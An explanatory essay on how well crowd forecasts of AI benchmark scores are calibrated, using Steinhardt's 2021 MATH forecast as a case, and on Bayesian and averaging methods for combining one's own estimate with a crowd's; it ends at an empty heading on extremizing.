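# Crowd forecasts of AI benchmark scores: how well calibrated they are, and how to update when one contradicts your own estimate

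## The 2021 forecast on competition mathematics, and the terms used to judge it

Forecasting platforms ask many people the same question about the future and combine their separate answers into a crowd forecast, which is a single probability distribution or median. A common question about artificial intelligence is what the best score by any AI system on a particular test will be by a particular date. Readers have to decide how much to trust the crowd forecast, which is hardest for those who know the field and expected a quite different number.

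Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was in that position in August 2021. His group had paid for forecasts on six questions about AI, two on geopolitics and four on future AI capabilities, and he discussed the answers in a blog post, *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (Bounded Regret, 2021). The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilistic forecasts. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains that such forecasters are typically paid under a proper scoring rule, which means they can expect to do best only by reporting what they believe.

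One of the questions was about MATH, a set of 12,500 problems, many of them from American high-school competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), including Steinhardt, had introduced it a few months earlier in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Each problem has a single final answer, which a program checks, so a nearly right solution gets no credit. The best language model they tried scored 6.9%. They also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

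Building larger models seemed unlikely to help much. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40% if accuracy kept rising with size as it had so far. The largest model they tested, GPT-3, had 1.75 × 10^11. Jack Clark used the phrase "The unbeatable MATH benchmark" in the headline of an issue of his newsletter, Import AI (2021).

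The Hypermind crowd's median for 30 June 2025 was 52%, with a range of about 40% to 60%, up from medians of 21% and 31% for the two years before. Steinhardt found the 52% figure hard to believe. He wrote that his own estimate would have been very uncertain, but that even the top end of his range might not have included 50%. A system that solved more than half of the problems would impress him. Still, he wrote, "I assume the forecasters are right and not me", though he was curious how they had got their numbers. He now expected more progress in AI over the next four years than he had before.

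Was that reasonable? It depends partly on how much weight a surprising median deserves given the spread that comes with it, and on whether a narrow spread ought to make the median more convincing or less. It also depends on who tends to be right when the crowd's number falls outside one informed person's range. One case can't settle either point. So there is a further question of what a record of resolved questions could show, a resolved question being one whose outcome the organisers have officially determined under its stated rules. (Steinhardt did later score the Hypermind forecasts against the results.)

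### Benchmarks and distributions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking them, which lets people compare AI systems by a single number. The state-of-the-art score is the highest score anyone has reported on the benchmark up to a given date. It can rise but can't fall, and one team can raise it even if no other team improves.

A forecaster who answers with a distribution assigns probabilities that add up to 100% across the possible scores. A median of 52% means the forecaster thinks the score is equally likely to fall above or below 52%. The 90% range runs from the 5th percentile of the distribution to the 95th. If those are 30% and 74%, the forecaster sees a one in twenty chance of a score below 30% and the same chance of a score above 74%.

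Platforms do not all display the same range, which makes crowd forecasts easy to misread. The page for Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) also lists a crowd forecast for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. For the best score before 2026 it shows 51.9%, with 40.1 to 62.5 in brackets, almost the same as the 40% to 60% range Steinhardt saw for MATH. But Metaculus question pages label the outer figures as the lower 25% and the upper 75%. On that reading, the bracket holds only the middle half of the distribution, and half of outcomes should fall outside such brackets even if the crowd is perfectly calibrated. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the matching 90% range would run from about 25% to about 79%. If the MATH range is a 90% range, it is therefore a much stronger claim than the similar-looking one for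 Humanity's Last Exam.

### What it means for a forecast to be well calibrated

An event correctly given a 10% chance still happens about one time in ten, so we have to test probabilities over many forecasts rather than one result. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Sam Marks explained to the entrants of a 2022 prediction contest that when a well-calibrated person gives events a 60% chance, about 60% of them happen, and likewise for other probabilities. He also warned that someone who picks a random team in every basketball game and gives it a 50% chance of winning will be well calibrated, even though these forecasts don't help predict who will win.

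The corresponding measure for ranges is coverage, the share of resolved questions whose outcome fell inside the stated range. A forecaster who gives 90% ranges on 20 questions should expect about 18 of the outcomes to fall inside them. If only 12 do, coverage is 60%, and the ranges were probably too narrow, a form of overconfidence that psychologists call overprecision. A smaller shortfall, such as 16 out of 20, could easily be bad luck. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that it takes many outcomes to tell good calibration from poor.

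Bias is a different fault, in which errors fall mostly on one side. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each forecast ten benchmark scores, giving a median of 50% and a 90% range of 40% to 60% every time.

- Ann sees two outcomes below 40%, two above 60% and six inside, three on each side of her median. She is overconfident but not biased.
- Ben sees all ten outcomes land between 52% and 59%. His coverage is perfect and his ranges, if anything, are too wide. But ten results in a row above an honest median would come up about once in a thousand times (for independent questions), so he is biased towards low scores.
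- Carla sees six outcomes between 54% and 59% and four between 63% and 68%. Her coverage is 60%, exactly as bad as Ann's.

Ann needs wider ranges, while Carla should keep hers the same width and move them up by ten points, after which they would contain every result. Reporting only the two women's coverage would not show this difference, which matters to someone in Steinhardt's position. If crowds are like Ann, he should treat 52% as less certain than it looks and allow for a wider range of results on both sides of it. If they are like Carla and repeatedly underestimate progress, he should respond to a crowd median far above his own by moving his estimate past it, which can feel perverse when the median already looks too high.

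### Boldness and confidence

Steinhardt remarked in his post that forecasters can make bold predictions even while they express a lot of uncertainty. The two properties come apart because they are about different features of the distribution. A forecast is bold if its median lies far from the present value. It is confident if its spread is narrow. With a current best score of 7%, all four combinations are possible (the numbers are invented):

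| Forecast | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and confident | 52% | 45% to 59% |
| Bold and unsure | 52% | 15% to 88% |
| Not bold, confident | 12% | 9% to 16% |
| Not bold, unsure | 12% | 7% to 60% |

An outcome of 30% would fall outside the two confident forecasters' ranges but inside those of the two unsure ones. I think people are wrong when they treat the third forecast as the modest one, as they tend to do because it stays close to the present.

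 It isn't modest, since it leaves almost no room for a good year.

By these definitions, the crowd's forecast for MATH was bold and, as stated, rather confident, since even the low end of its range was nearly six times the existing score. Steinhardt's forecast had a low median and a lot of uncertainty. The crowd's median was at or above the top of his range, so his own median must have been well below theirs.

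It is less clear how confident the individual forecasters were. Steinhardt cautioned that the range might be artificially narrow because Hypermind restricted how people could enter their forecasts, and later specified that in some cases the platform limited the standard deviation. A crowd's range can also mislead if a platform draws it from the members' medians alone. Ten people might each have a 90% range of 20% to 80% and still put their medians between 48% and 56%. A plot of the medians would show how closely they agree, but hardly anything about how unsure each of them is.

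### Why benchmark scores are awkward to forecast

The scale stops at 100%, so equal gains in percentage points are not equally hard. Forecasters sometimes deal with this by working in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which has no upper or lower limit. An increase of one unit takes a score from 7% to 17%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to only 96%. The crowd's path for MATH, whose acceleration struck Steinhardt, looks less strange on this scale. In percentage points, the medians climb by about 8 a year up to mid-2023, then by 10, then by 21. In log-odds, they climb by roughly 0.7 a year, then 0.5, then 0.9. A good part of the acceleration therefore comes from the choice of scale, though this doesn't show that the crowd was right, because scores need not rise steadily in log-odds.

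Scores also jump when somebody finds a new method. The figure of 10^35 parameters rests on the assumption that nobody does, and Hendrycks and colleagues said that large gains would probably need new algorithms. Their own experiments suggested how much a change of method could help. After extra training on a large collection of mathematics exercises, a small model performed about as well as one 130 times its size. But accuracy fell when they had models write out a solution step by step before answering. The median forecast of 52% was in effect a prediction that someone would find a method that worked, and would do so within four years.

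The median can be a misleading summary when scores might jump. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of about 15% if no new method arrives and about 65% if one does, with little in between. Raising the chance of a new method from 45% to 55% then moves the median from about 20% to about 55%, so two people who disagree only slightly about that chance can report very different medians. This probably doesn't explain all of Steinhardt's disagreement, since he doubted that even the top of his range reached 50%, but it is a reason to ask for the whole distribution before concluding that two forecasters have very different expectations.

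A new benchmark also has very little history to extrapolate from. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 post suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks changed after publication, and gave the example of LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The best score on LAMBADA rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. The crowd expected a similar rise on MATH to take four times as long. LAMBADA is only one example, though, and the commenter chose it with hindsight.

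The last difficulty is that a state-of-the-art score depends on more than what AI systems can do. Somebody has to run the test and report the result, and the score depends on what they allow. Letting the model use a calculator can raise it, and so can taking a vote among many attempts at the same problem. Problems from public competitions are on the web, often with their solutions, so a model may have been trained on some of them. The rules for the MATH question covered several of these points. A model could write out intermediate steps and could train on anything except the test problems. Its makers did not have to release it, so long as they reported the score in a paper or through an official channel by 30 June. Steinhardt would decide ambiguous cases.

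Other questions count different results. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) was about the ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles. It counted only the first-prize winner's accuracy, as listed in one column of the organiser's leaderboard, so a far better result outside the contest would not have changed the answer. Even careful rules leave room for argument, and Bosse and colleagues note that people still dispute resolutions. A forecaster can also be right about the technology but wrong on the question because a laboratory published its result after the deadline.

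## How Bayes' rule treats a crowd's forecast as evidence

When Steinhardt assumed that the forecasters were right, he replaced his own estimate with theirs. He could also have ignored them or moved partway toward their forecast. Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for how evidence should change a belief, offers a way to choose. You start with a probability for each possible outcome (the prior), multiply each one by the chance of seeing the evidence if that outcome were true (the likelihood), and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

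Here the evidence is the crowd's forecast. Updating on it requires estimating how likely the crowd would be to give a median of 52% if the best score were going to be 30%, and how likely if it were going to be 60%. Both likelihoods depend on how that crowd tends to err.

### Forecasters as measuring instruments

Decision theorists worked this idea out in the 1970s. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented what he called the first theory of using experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compared a person who states probabilities to a ruler or a pendulum. In their "external approach", an investigator treats a stated probability as a reading from an instrument, which may be a poor one, and uses Bayes' rule to update their own probability.

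Lindley and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who always gives a 60% chance of rain before wet days and a 40% chance before dry ones. Anyone who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 60%, so the forecaster is extremely useful despite being badly calibrated. In a less extreme case, an investigator thinks rain is as likely as not and expects the forecaster's log-odds to average +1 before wet days and −1 before dry ones, but to vary widely around those averages. With the amount of variation Lindley and colleagues chose, the investigator should multiply the forecaster's log-odds by 1.6, so that a stated 67% becomes 75% and a stated 82% becomes 92%.

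An investigator with no other information can take a well-calibrated forecaster's number at face value, but one who has other evidence needs to combine it with the forecast. The follow-up paper, *Combining Expert Judgments* (Morris, 1977), proved that for a single calibrated expert and a continuous quantity (benchmark scores are close enough to continuous), the decision maker should multiply the expert's distribution by their own prior. Values that both people consider plausible then get most of the probability.

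Treating a crowd's forecast as new evidence works if the crowd's evidence is separate from your own, which it often isn't. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) presents a model that allows for dependence between sources and gives manageable formulas when the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

### Two forecasts with separate errors

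Suppose your median for the best score on some benchmark is 25%, with a 90% range of 12% to 45%. The crowd's median is 52%, with a 90% range of 30% to 73%. (These numbers are invented.) Each median falls outside the other forecast's 90% range.

The calculation is easier in log-odds. Lindley and colleagues preferred that scale for stated probabilities because a bell curve extends forever in both directions, so it can't properly fit a number confined between 0 and 1. They also thought that people judge probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely than those near a half, which makes a constant error size more plausible in log-odds. The first reason also applies to benchmark scores, and the second may too, though that is more of a guess.

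In the simplest model, each median equals the eventual result plus an error. The errors are normal, average zero and have nothing to do with each other. The prior is flat, meaning that before seeing either forecast you favoured no value over any other. Call your median in log-odds m₁ and the standard deviation of your error σ₁ (roughly its typical size), and call the crowd's m₂ and σ₂. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a third bell curve, with these properties:

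- weight on the crowd: w = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)
- combined median: m = (1 − w)m₁ + w·m₂
- combined variance (the square of the standard deviation): σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The forecaster with the smaller errors gets more weight. For the example, the steps are:

1. Convert to log-odds. Your median becomes −1.099, and your range −1.992 to −0.201. The crowd's median becomes 0.080, and its range −0.847 to 0.995.
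2. Find the standard deviations. A normal 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide (1.645 on each side), so yours is 1.792/3.29 = 0.545 and the crowd's is 1.842/3.29 = 0.560. The variances are 0.297 and 0.313.
3. Find the weight on the crowd, which is 0.297/0.610, or about 0.486.
4. Find the combined median, 0.514 × (−1.099) + 0.486 × 0.080 = −0.526. Converted back, that is 37%.
5. Find the combined variance, 0.297 × 0.313/0.610 = 0.152. The standard deviation is 0.390, so the 90% range is −0.526 ± 0.642, or 24% to 53%.

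Measured in log-odds, you and the crowd are almost equally confident, so your updated estimate falls near the middle of the two forecasts. The crowd's range is wider in percentage points (43 against your 33) mostly because the same distance in log-odds covers more percentage points near 50%.

It can be reasonable to move this far towards a crowd median that falls outside your 90% range. Your range is a claim about the outcome, and the crowd's median is only an estimate of that outcome, with its own error. If two forecasters have equally wide, perfectly calibrated 90% ranges and their errors are independent, each one's median will fall outside the other's range about a quarter of the time, so this sort of disagreement is fairly ordinary.

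### When both forecasters make the same mistakes

In AI forecasting, your errors are unlikely to be independent of the crowd's. You have probably read the same papers and looked at the same plots of past scores. If a new training method that nobody expected raises scores, both forecasts will be too low.

The usual measure of this is the error correlation, ρ. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together in fixed proportion. The formulas become:

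- weight on the crowd: w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)
- combined variance: σ² = (1 − ρ²)σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

When the two spreads are similar, it is simpler to split each error into a shared part, identical for you and the crowd, and a private part. With ρ = 0.6, the shared part has variance 0.6 × 0.545 × 0.560 = 0.183, which leaves private variances of about 0.114 for you and 0.131 for the crowd. Combining the forecasts can reduce only the private errors. Applying the earlier formula to the private variances gives the crowd a weight of 0.114/0.245, or about 0.465, and a combined private variance of 0.061. Adding back the shared variance gives a total variance of 0.244, or a standard deviation of 0.494.

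The combined median is then −0.550 in log-odds, still about 37%, but the 90% range widens to 20–57%. If you wrongly assume independence here, your median will be nearly right but your range will be too narrow.

Correlation between your errors and the crowd's also changes how surprising the disagreement is. Your median and the crowd's are 1.179 apart in log-odds. If the errors are independent, the gap between two such forecasts has a standard deviation of √0.610 = 0.781, so yours is about 1.5 standard deviations wide, and a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in eight. If ρ = 0.6, the shared part of the error cancels when you subtract one forecast from the other, and the standard deviation of the gap falls to 0.494. The same disagreement is then about 2.4 standard deviations wide, and a gap at least that large would turn up only about one time in sixty.

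I think a disagreement matters even when both sides have the same evidence, though people often dismiss it because they assume the other side knows nothing new. Two people working from the same evidence should make similar forecasts. If they don't, at least one of them has probably given too narrow a range, or they share less evidence than they thought.

Steinhardt chose to defer completely, which means giving the crowd a weight of 1. The formula gives that weight when ρ = σ₂/σ₁, which happens if your error is the crowd's error plus some extra mistakes of your own, so that you know nothing the crowd missed. In the invented example, no correlation could justify full deference, because your spread is slightly smaller than the crowd's and ρ can't exceed 1. But someone who knows a benchmark well and has little practice at forecasting might have a much larger true spread than the one they wrote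 down.

The same reasoning limits how much a crowd gains from its size. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If n forecasters have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, they are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At ρ = 0.6, a hundred people are equivalent to about 1.7. So having a hundred members doesn't justify giving a crowd a hundred times your own weight.

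### Correcting for overconfidence

The calculation so far assumes that both stated ranges are well calibrated. Suppose instead that a forecaster's past 90% ranges contained only half of the outcomes. Those ranges extended 1.645 stated standard deviations on each side of the median. In a normal distribution, the middle half of outcomes lies within 0.674 true standard deviations of the median. These distances are equal, so the true standard deviation is 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4, times the stated one.

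Multiplying by this factor corrects only the width. If the forecaster is also biased, as Carla was, the forecast first needs to be shifted to offset its average past error. Suppose the crowd's medians had usually been 0.5 too low in log-odds, and yours had no such bias. You would read the crowd's 52% as 64% before combining it with your forecast. With independent errors and the ranges as stated, the combined forecast would be 43% instead of 37%.

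Whose range you widen matters a great deal:

| Ranges used | Error correlation | Weight on the crowd | Combined median | Combined 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both as stated | 0 | 0.49 | 37% | 24% to 53% |
| Both as stated | 0.6 | 0.47 | 37% | 20% to 57% |
| Crowd's widened | 0 | 0.14 | 28% | 15% to 47% |
| Yours widened | 0 | 0.85 | 48% | 28% to 68% |
| Both widened | 0 | 0.49 | 37% | 11% to 74% |
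| Both widened | 0.6 | 0.47 | 37% | 7% to 81% |

If you widen only the crowd's range, you barely move from your own forecast. People can easily rationalize doing this because they have usually heard that crowds are overconfident and have rarely checked their own record. If you widen only your own range, you move most of the way to the crowd's forecast. If you widen both by the same factor, the median stays where it was because the ratio of the variances is unchanged, but the range becomes enormous. The disagreement also becomes unremarkable, since with ρ = 0.6 the gap is then only about one standard deviation.

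The table leaves out the case where you widen only the crowd's range and keep ρ at 0.6. The crowd's weight is then −0.12, and your median drops from 25% to 22%, away from the crowd's. In the model, the crowd's errors are now in the same direction as yours but much larger, so a crowd median above yours suggests that a shared mistake has pushed both forecasts up. The weight is negative whenever ρ exceeds σ₁/σ₂, which here is 0.4. I wouldn't act on this result, because it relies on knowing the correlation far better than anyone is likely to.

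*Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) tested the normal model on forecasts of growth in American gross national product from four leading econometric models between 1971 and 1982. It estimated 48 correlations between the econometric models' errors, covering each pair of models on two versions of the growth rate and four forecast horizons, and all were between 0.82 and 0.96. With estimated correlations, the normal model often gave negative weights and performed badly. In one case, with correlations estimated from just five past quarters, the combined forecast was −9.0%, although the four forecasts ranged from 3.3% to 8.5% and actual growth was 6.8%.

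They then assumed that all the correlations were zero, which was plainly false. The average size of the errors was about 9% smaller than with the full model, and a simple average of the four forecasts gave the same improvement. This fits the invented example, where the correlation hardly affected the median as long as the two spreads were similar. But they scored only single numbers and did not test ranges, which are what a false assumption of independence distorts.

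### Heavy tails

In the normal model, neither formula for the combined variance includes the two medians, so the combined range is just as narrow (in log-odds) when the forecasters contradict each other as when they agree.

Suppose the crowd's median had been 80%, with a 90% range of 61% to 91%, which is the same spread in log-odds as before. With independent errors, the normal model gives a median of 53% and a 90% range of 37% to 68%. That median is outside both your range and the crowd's, so it makes more sense to suspect that one of the two forecasts is wrong than to be confident in the combined one.

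The model can't represent that suspicion, because a normal distribution makes very large errors almost impossible. In practice they are more common. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, modelled overconfidence as the ratio of the true standard deviation to the stated one. They treated that ratio as uncertain, with 1 as its most likely value and larger values possible. If the ratio is exactly 1, about 5% of results fall more than two stated standard deviations from the forecast. With the amount of uncertainty about the ratio that fitted physical and environmental measurements, about 25% do, and with the amount that fitted projections of population and energy use, almost half do.

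The energy forecasters gave upper and lower values without attaching a probability to them, so the energy figure depends on the researchers' assumption that these values were one standard deviation from the centre. That assumption was generous to the forecasters, who would have been even more overconfident if they had meant a 90% range.

The single widening factor of 2.4 is too simple, because some ranges are about right and others are far too narrow, and you don't know in advance which kind you have. Averaging over bell curves of different widths gives a distribution with heavy tails, in which very large errors are rare but plausible. The t-distribution is a common choice. In *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983), Lindley recommended it over the normal distribution for combining several people's means and standard deviations. Its tails get heavier as a parameter called the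 degrees of freedom gets lower.

If the earlier 25% and 80% forecasts keep their stated 90% ranges but both are given t-distributions with two degrees of freedom, multiplying them produces a distribution with two peaks, near 26% and 79%. Halfway between the peaks, the probability density on the log-odds scale is only about a quarter as high as at the peaks. This means you think one forecast is about right and the other is a large mistake. The median is a poor summary of such a belief, as it is for a score that might jump.

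For the original pair, 25% and 52%, the same tails give two peaks, at about 29% and 47%, with a shallow dip between them. With three degrees of freedom there is only one peak. The compromise of 37% is therefore reasonable for this pair, but a compromise becomes less reasonable as the gap between the two estimates grows. The size of this effect depends on how heavy the tails are, and it takes a long record to learn how often very large errors occur.

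Tails that are too thin can also let one overconfident forecaster override everybody else. Hammitt and Shlyakhter combined the judgements of 16 climate scientists about how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Most gave distributions consistent with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, but one gave a minimum of 0.06°C and a maximum of 1°C. A Bayesian rule that multiplies distributions gives zero probability to any value that even one person rules out, so all the combined probability landed between 0.7 and 1°C, the only values nobody had ruled out. When they first added heavy tails to every distribution, the result was close to what they got by leaving that scientist out.

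The combined 98% range without him was 1.6 to 2.8°C, much narrower than most of the scientists' own ranges. It stayed about as narrow even when the researchers assumed high dependence among the scientists. This seems to conflict with Winkler, whose combined distribution was quite sensitive to dependence. But the two papers represent dependence with different mathematics, so anyone allowing for "high dependence" still has to specify its form.

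### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlated errors often come from shared information, the case Clemen studied in *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987). Forecasting platforms make the problem worse because people can see each other's answers, so information can pass in either direction before you combine any forecasts.

Suppose you published your 25% forecast, and the crowd read it and moved halfway towards you in log-odds. Their 52% already includes your estimate, so their own evidence must have pointed to about 78%. If their evidence was as good as yours and separate from it, then 52% is the right combined median and needs no further adjustment. If you average your forecast with theirs again, your evidence gets three quarters of the weight and theirs only one quarter.

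The opposite mistake, giving the crowd too much weight, is probably more common. It happens when you see the crowd's number before making up your mind and move towards it without noticing. Suppose your own evidence pointed to 17%, but you moved 30% of the way towards the crowd, to 25%. If you then apply the weights for independent errors, the crowd ends up with about 64% of the total weight instead of 49%. You can avoid this by writing down your forecast and its range before you look at the crowd's.

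Double counting is harder to avoid when you and the crowd both relied on a third source, such as a well-known chart of past benchmark scores. Even though neither of you copied the other, a mistake in the chart will appear in both forecasts. If you can identify the source, it's better to count it once and combine it with whatever each of you added. Usually you can't tell what the crowd added, so you have to guess how correlated the two forecasts' errors are.

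### What you would need to know

To use the model properly, you need a prior, the size of your own errors and of the crowd's, and the correlation between those errors. Forecasters rarely have any of these. A platform may publish its record on AI questions, but few people have written down enough benchmark forecasts of their own to measure their errors.

The correlation is harder still to estimate, because you need resolved questions that you and the crowd forecast independently. Even with 20 such questions, which would be a lot, if your errors and the crowd's had a correlation of 0.6, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Across that range, the combined median would hardly change, but the gap in the example would go from 1.7 standard deviations, which is unremarkable, to about 3.4, which would be very hard to explain unless at least one forecaster was overconfident.

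The flat prior is usually harmless when both forecasts are fairly precise, but your prior beliefs matter more when you trust the forecasts less. Suppose you had expected a score of 50%, with a 90% range of 10% to 90%, based on experience with other benchmarks that wasn't reflected in either forecast. Adding this prior to the original example with independent errors moves the median only from 37% to 38%. But if you have widened both forecasts by a factor of 2.4, the same prior moves the median to 41% and narrows the 90% range from 11–74% to 16–72%.

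When the record is short, you can also start with a prior about the errors. Clemen and Winkler first assumed that the four economic models were equally accurate and that every pair had the same error correlation, 0.7. They then gradually updated those assumptions using the past errors. This performed much better than relying on the past errors alone, and about as well as the simple average. The more weight they gave to their starting assumptions, the closer the four models' weights came to being equal.

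## Averaging the two forecasts, and the argument for equal weight

Without a record of past errors, you can still combine your forecast with the crowd's by a fixed rule, and the simplest is to weight them equally. The midpoint of the two medians, 25% and 52%, is 38.5%, or 38% if you average them in log-odds. Averaging whole distributions takes more thought because there are several ways to do it, and they produce quite different ranges.

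### Three ways to combine distributions

The most common method is to average the probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. In the running example, you give a score above 50% a chance of about 2% and the crowd gives it about 56%, so the average is about 29%. Doing the same for every possible score produces a full distribution.

To average the quantiles, you start from a probability instead of a score. The combined 5th percentile is halfway between the two forecasts' 5th percentiles, and the same rule gives the median and every other percentile. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, describe the two methods as vertical and horizontal averaging. On a graph with score on the horizontal axis and cumulative probability on the vertical axis, averaging probabilities gives the vertical midpoint between the two curves, and averaging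 quantiles gives the horizontal midpoint.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the two densities, as Bayes' rule does, but first raises each one to a power that serves as its weight. With F for cumulative probability, Q for a quantile and f for density, the equal-weight versions are:

- linear pool: F(x) = ½F₁(x) + ½F₂(x)
- quantile average: Q(p) = ½Q₁(p) + ½Q₂(p)
- logarithmic pool: f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^½ × f₂(x)^½

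Kascha and Ravazzolo (2009), in *Combining Inflation Density Forecasts*, give a formula for the logarithmic pool of normal distributions. You divide each forecast's weight by its variance. The pooled mean is the average of the forecasts' means, weighted by these quotients, and the pooled variance is one divided by their sum. Here, 0.5/0.297 = 1.68 and 0.5/0.313 = 1.60, so the pooled variance is 1/3.28 = 0.305 and the median is −0.525 in log-odds, or 37%.

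The table gives the median and 90% range from each method. The last column does the same for the more extreme crowd median of 80%, and the bottom row gives the Bayesian result for independent errors.

| Method | Medians of 25% and 52% | Medians of 25% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 37% (14% to 69%) | 53% (14% to 89%) |
| Average the quantiles (in log-odds) | 38% (19% to 60%) | 54% (32% to 74%) |
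| Logarithmic pool, weights of ½ | 37% (19% to 59%) | 53% (31% to 73%) |
| Bayes' rule, independent errors | 37% (24% to 53%) | 53% (37% to 68%) |

The medians hardly differ. Averaging the probabilities gives the widest range because the disagreement between the forecasts adds to the spread. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, gives the formula. The variance of the combined distribution is the average of the separate variances plus the average squared distance of their means from the combined mean. In log-odds, the average variance is 0.305. Each mean is about 0.59 from the combined mean, which adds 0.348 when squared, so more than half of the combined variance comes from the disagreement.

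The other methods produce ranges that don't reflect how far apart the two forecasts are. When the crowd's median goes from 52% to 80%, those ranges shift upward but get no wider in log-odds, the same fault that made the normal model look overconfident. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with one peak near each forecast and requires no assumption about heavy tails.

The logarithmic pool differs from the Bayesian calculation only in its weights. Bayes' rule with independent errors gives each forecast a weight of 1, for a total of 2. For two equally precise forecasts with error correlation ρ, the matching total is 2/(1 + ρ), which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6. Weights of ½ are therefore right only if the errors are perfectly correlated, and otherwise the range is somewhat too wide. Weights that add up to 1 are convenient, though, because you get the same answer whether you pool first and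 then update on new evidence, or let both forecasters update and then pool, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains.

### Probabilities or quantiles

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, argued for averaging quantiles. They proved that both averages have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. They then tested both on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, an American survey of economists. The quantile average did better both when the probability average was underconfident and when it was overconfident. According to *Forecast combinations*, their explanation is that the quantile average can improve even on a forecast that was already too narrow because it also has a better shape, with less probability in the far tails and more in the regions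 on either side of the centre.

Cooke (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, using 49 studies of expert judgement. He tested whether outcomes fell at the stated percentiles as often as they should. A test at the 5% level would reject a perfectly calibrated method in two or three of the 49 studies, but it rejected the quantile average in 28. When Cooke weighted the experts by their measured performance, the test rejected the combination in only three.

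These results are compatible if the individual forecasters differed in how overconfident they were. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that if each forecaster's spread is right on average, the averaged probabilities are too spread out, by an amount that grows with the disagreement. If the forecasters are overconfident, this extra spread corrects some of their overconfidence, but not always all of it. If ten overconfident forecasters agree, for example, their average is just as overconfident as they are.

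Taylor and Meng suggest averaging at an angle between vertical and horizontal, and using past data to choose the angle. Someone with a single benchmark forecast has no such data, so averaging the probabilities is probably the safer default, because its main risk is a range that is too wide and because the range widens when the forecasts are far apart.

### Why averages do well

Suppose the best score turns out to be 40%. You were 15 points too low and the crowd was 12 points too high, for a mean error of 13.5 points, but the average of the two medians, 38.5%, is off by only 1.5. If the score is 60% instead, you were 35 points too low and the crowd was 8 too low. The mean error is then 21.5 points, and the average of the medians is off by the same amount.

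In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) say that two estimates "bracket" the truth when they fall on different sides of it. The average of the two then has a smaller error than the mean of their individual errors, whereas if both fall on the same side, its error equals that mean. Larrick and Soll found that people commonly miss this and expect an average to be no more accurate than the typical judge. If two forecasters are unbiased and their errors are normally distributed, they bracket the truth half the time when the errors are independent, but only about three times in ten when the errors have a correlation of 0.6.

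Those comparisons use absolute errors. With squared errors, which penalise large misses more heavily, the average of the two medians has a smaller error than the medians' mean error, even when they don't bracket the outcome. For a score of 60%, the mean squared error of the two medians is 644.5 and the squared error of their average is 462.25. The difference, 182.25, is a quarter of the squared gap between the medians and is the same for any outcome. Krüger shows that for a family of proper scoring rules, including the continuous ranked probability score for full distributions, averaging the probabilities improves on the forecasters' mean score by an amount that measures their disagreement.

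The guarantee only compares the average forecast with the two forecasters' mean error, so the better forecaster can still beat the average, as the crowd did when the score was 60%. But it is hard to know in advance which forecaster will be better. Kascha and Ravazzolo combined inflation forecasts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand, and in almost all cases the combination was much more accurate than the single model with the best past record.

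Equal weights are often hard to improve on, as Clemen and Winkler found with their four economic models. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on past accuracy ought to do better. The usual explanation in *Forecast combinations* is that weights estimated from a short record are inaccurate, and even the ideal weights often improve the forecast too little to make up for that. Krüger proves that equal weights are optimal if all the forecasters are equally good and every pair disagrees by the same amount on average. You and the crowd make only one pair, so the second condition always holds, and equal weights are optimal if you and the crowd are equally good.

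Averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Suppose the true score is 60%, and both you and the crowd tend to underestimate AI progress by 15 points. Your forecast of 25% then has a random error of −20 points, and the crowd's 52% has one of +7. Averaging shrinks the random error to −6.5 but leaves the bias at −15, which gives 38.5%. With a hundred independent forecasters, the random error would almost disappear and the average would be close to 45%, still 15 points too low. It would also look more trustworthy, because it would barely change as more people joined.

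### Extremizing

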